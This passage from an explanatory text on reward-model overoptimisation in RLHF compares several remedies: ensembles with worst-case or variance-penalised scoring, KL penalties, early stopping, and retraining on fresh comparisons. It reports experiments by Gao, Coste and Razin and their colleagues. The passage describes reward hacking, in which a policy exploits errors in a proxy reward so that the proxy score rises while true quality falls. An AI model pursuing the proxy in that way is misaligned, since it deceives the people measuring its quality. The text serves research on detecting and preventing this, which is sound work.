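Suppose one of five reward models scores a response 10 points too high and the others score it correctly. The mean is then 2 points too high, and the variance is 16. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty subtracts 8 points from the mean, so the combined score is 6 points too low and training on it does not push the policy towards the response. Taking the lowest score gives the correct value. But if all five models score the response 10 points too high, the variance is zero, and none of the three methods removes any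 of the error.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with smaller, open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and each of the five main proxies had 44 million. They trained the proxies both on clean labels and on labels with 25% flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators.

With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the average for single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods showed no overoptimisation, but mean optimisation did when the labels were noisy, since a large enough error in one member still raises the average.

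With PPO, the two conservative methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Ensembles of four and five members gave similar results, so adding many more members would probably help little.

These gains are large, but the experiment favours ensembles in one respect, because the gold model determines both the training labels and the final scores, so a bias that human annotators share would count as correct. The five members also started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons. They differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data, so they may share many errors. Coste and colleagues did not test whether ensembles still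 help when developers keep collecting new human comparisons during training. Scoring every response with five reward models also takes more computation than using one.

### Limits on optimisation

Developers can limit optimisation by choosing a smaller n, stopping reinforcement learning early, or penalising divergence from the initial policy. With a penalty, the training reward becomes

r(x, y) − c × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

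where c sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence. The penalty discourages responses that the initial policy would rarely write, which are also the ones the reward model is least likely to have seen in training.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not produce a better policy at any given KL, and it allowed the proxy score to rise further above the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Coste and colleagues' results are compatible with it, because the penalty was most useful when combined with an ensemble, which changes the reward itself.

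Developers cannot use the proxy score to decide when to stop optimising, because it keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. They need to have people judge the policy's outputs at several stages, or use some other independent measure. The stopping point does not have to be exact, since under the best-of-n formula a distance d 20% above or below the optimum still gives 96% of the maximum gain.

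### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model before optimising further. This brings the training data closer to the responses the reward model has to score.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning formula. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and assume that α and β stay the same and distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

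d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single round is βd log k. A single round's gold score peaks at βd, so four rounds would multiply that score by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4, at the same distance. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. In this calculation, new comparisons also leave α unchanged, so they do not reduce the ordinary selection effect of noisy scores.

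Razin and colleagues' mixtures provide more direct evidence for training on the policy's responses, though only for one round. Replacing half of the response pairs for the UltraFeedback prompts with pairs from the initial policy raised accuracy on that policy's responses by 5.3 points and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by only 0.4. Replacing the other half raised accuracy on the policy's responses by another 2.0 points but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback by a further 12.8. Retraining only on the latest responses may therefore make the reward model worse at judging other kinds, including those the policy could return to later.
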